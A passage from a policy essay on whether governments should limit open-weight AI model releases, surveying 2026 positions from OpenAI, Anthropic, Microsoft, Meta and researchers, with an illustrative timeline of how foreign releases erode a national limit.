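OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also asked for faster defence. In an August 2026 post, *The Defender's Window*, he wrote that open-weight models were "only a few months behind the frontier" in cyber skills and that the next one would probably make the threat much worse. He told companies to use AI to find and help fix flaws in their systems and to sort security alerts, and to get approved for restricted models before an attack. He didn't ask governments to stop the next open-weight model's release. OpenAI sells tools for the defensive work he recommended, but much of his advice would apply with any capable model.

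Improving defences takes longer than publishing a model. A hospital can't replace an old scanner or rewrite its booking software in the few months before an open-weight model catches up, which is a reason for governments to seek a delay as well as better defences.

### What companies and researchers want

The open letter of July 2026 responded to reports that US officials might restrict Chinese models. It had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both offer mostly closed models.

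Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That would avoid rules based on speculation, but by the time a published model has caused harm, nobody can withdraw it.

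Amodei, replying for Anthropic, asked for three measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

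Meta signed the letter, but its position has become more cautious. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that keeping models closed would mostly hurt America and its allies, since hostile states could steal the weights anyway. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Open-model researchers also disagree about how much new regulation is needed. Lambert's newsletter, *Interconnects*, and the research group EleutherAI both signed the letter. Petropoulos and colleagues also support openness, but want it combined with technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation for misuse.

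Others want to limit the release of models above a certain level of danger. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early case for this by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argued that some future models might be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. MacCarthy would put the limit into law by banning any model that fails its test.

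Much of the public argument has been about a general ban, which neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories support. It is harder to decide what should happen to a model that fails a safety test, and Amodei doesn't say in his post. If the developer may still publish the weights, the test gives defenders a warning but doesn't keep the model from attackers. If the developer may not publish them, the government has banned that model, and many of the letter's signatories would probably object.

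### What if developers abroad publish anyway?

The hardest objection to any national limit is that another country's developers can publish a similar model. Attackers need only one suitable model, so the time a rule gains depends on the first developer outside it:

time gained = first release by a developer outside the rule − first release without the rule

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of skill in January. Without any limits, a Chinese developer would publish a similar model in May, an American one in July, and a developer in a third country in December.

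| Which countries stop the release | First open-weight model at that level | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | May, from China | None |
| China alone | July, from the United States | 2 months |
| Both | December, from a third country | 7 months |

The dates are made up, but they show why the objection is strong against a limit that only the United States imposes. Such a limit could even make things worse for the United States. One Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models, and another says that export controls on open models would do little about misuse in the United States.

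The objection now applies to China as well. If Beijing had blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro, people could soon have downloaded Amazon's Ergo, which is nearly as good overall. No published independent test shows whether Ergo is also nearly as good at hacking.

Even a short delay can be useful, but only if defenders use the time. In the earlier example, the hospital group was 30 days late in fixing its software in two situations. Two extra months would give it 30 days to spare in both.

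The assumption that foreign developers will always publish their weights is also becoming less reliable. According to an article on Lawfare, one of the basic errors of US policy is the belief that America can't regulate AI because China won't. Recent Chinese releases give some support to the article's view. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their models' offensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest main model. They link these decisions to a series of warnings from the Chinese government, including the October draft.

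The draft can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, and it had removed cyber material from the model's training data, which it would have had to do before then. Beijing was reported to be considering controls in July, so Moonshot may have been preparing for those controls. It may also have worried about its reputation or wanted to avoid helping criminals. Alibaba had withheld some of its best models before the draft, and it can earn more from a model that customers have to rent.

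MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market to persuade China to cooperate. A developer that gives its weights away loses little if Americans stop downloading them, but Z.ai and Moonshot also sell hosted services and would not want to lose American customers. The two governments would still have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous and trust each other's tests. Amodei thinks they might manage this for biological weapons, which threaten both countries. Agreement on hacking would be harder, because each government has uses for models that can break into the other's computers.
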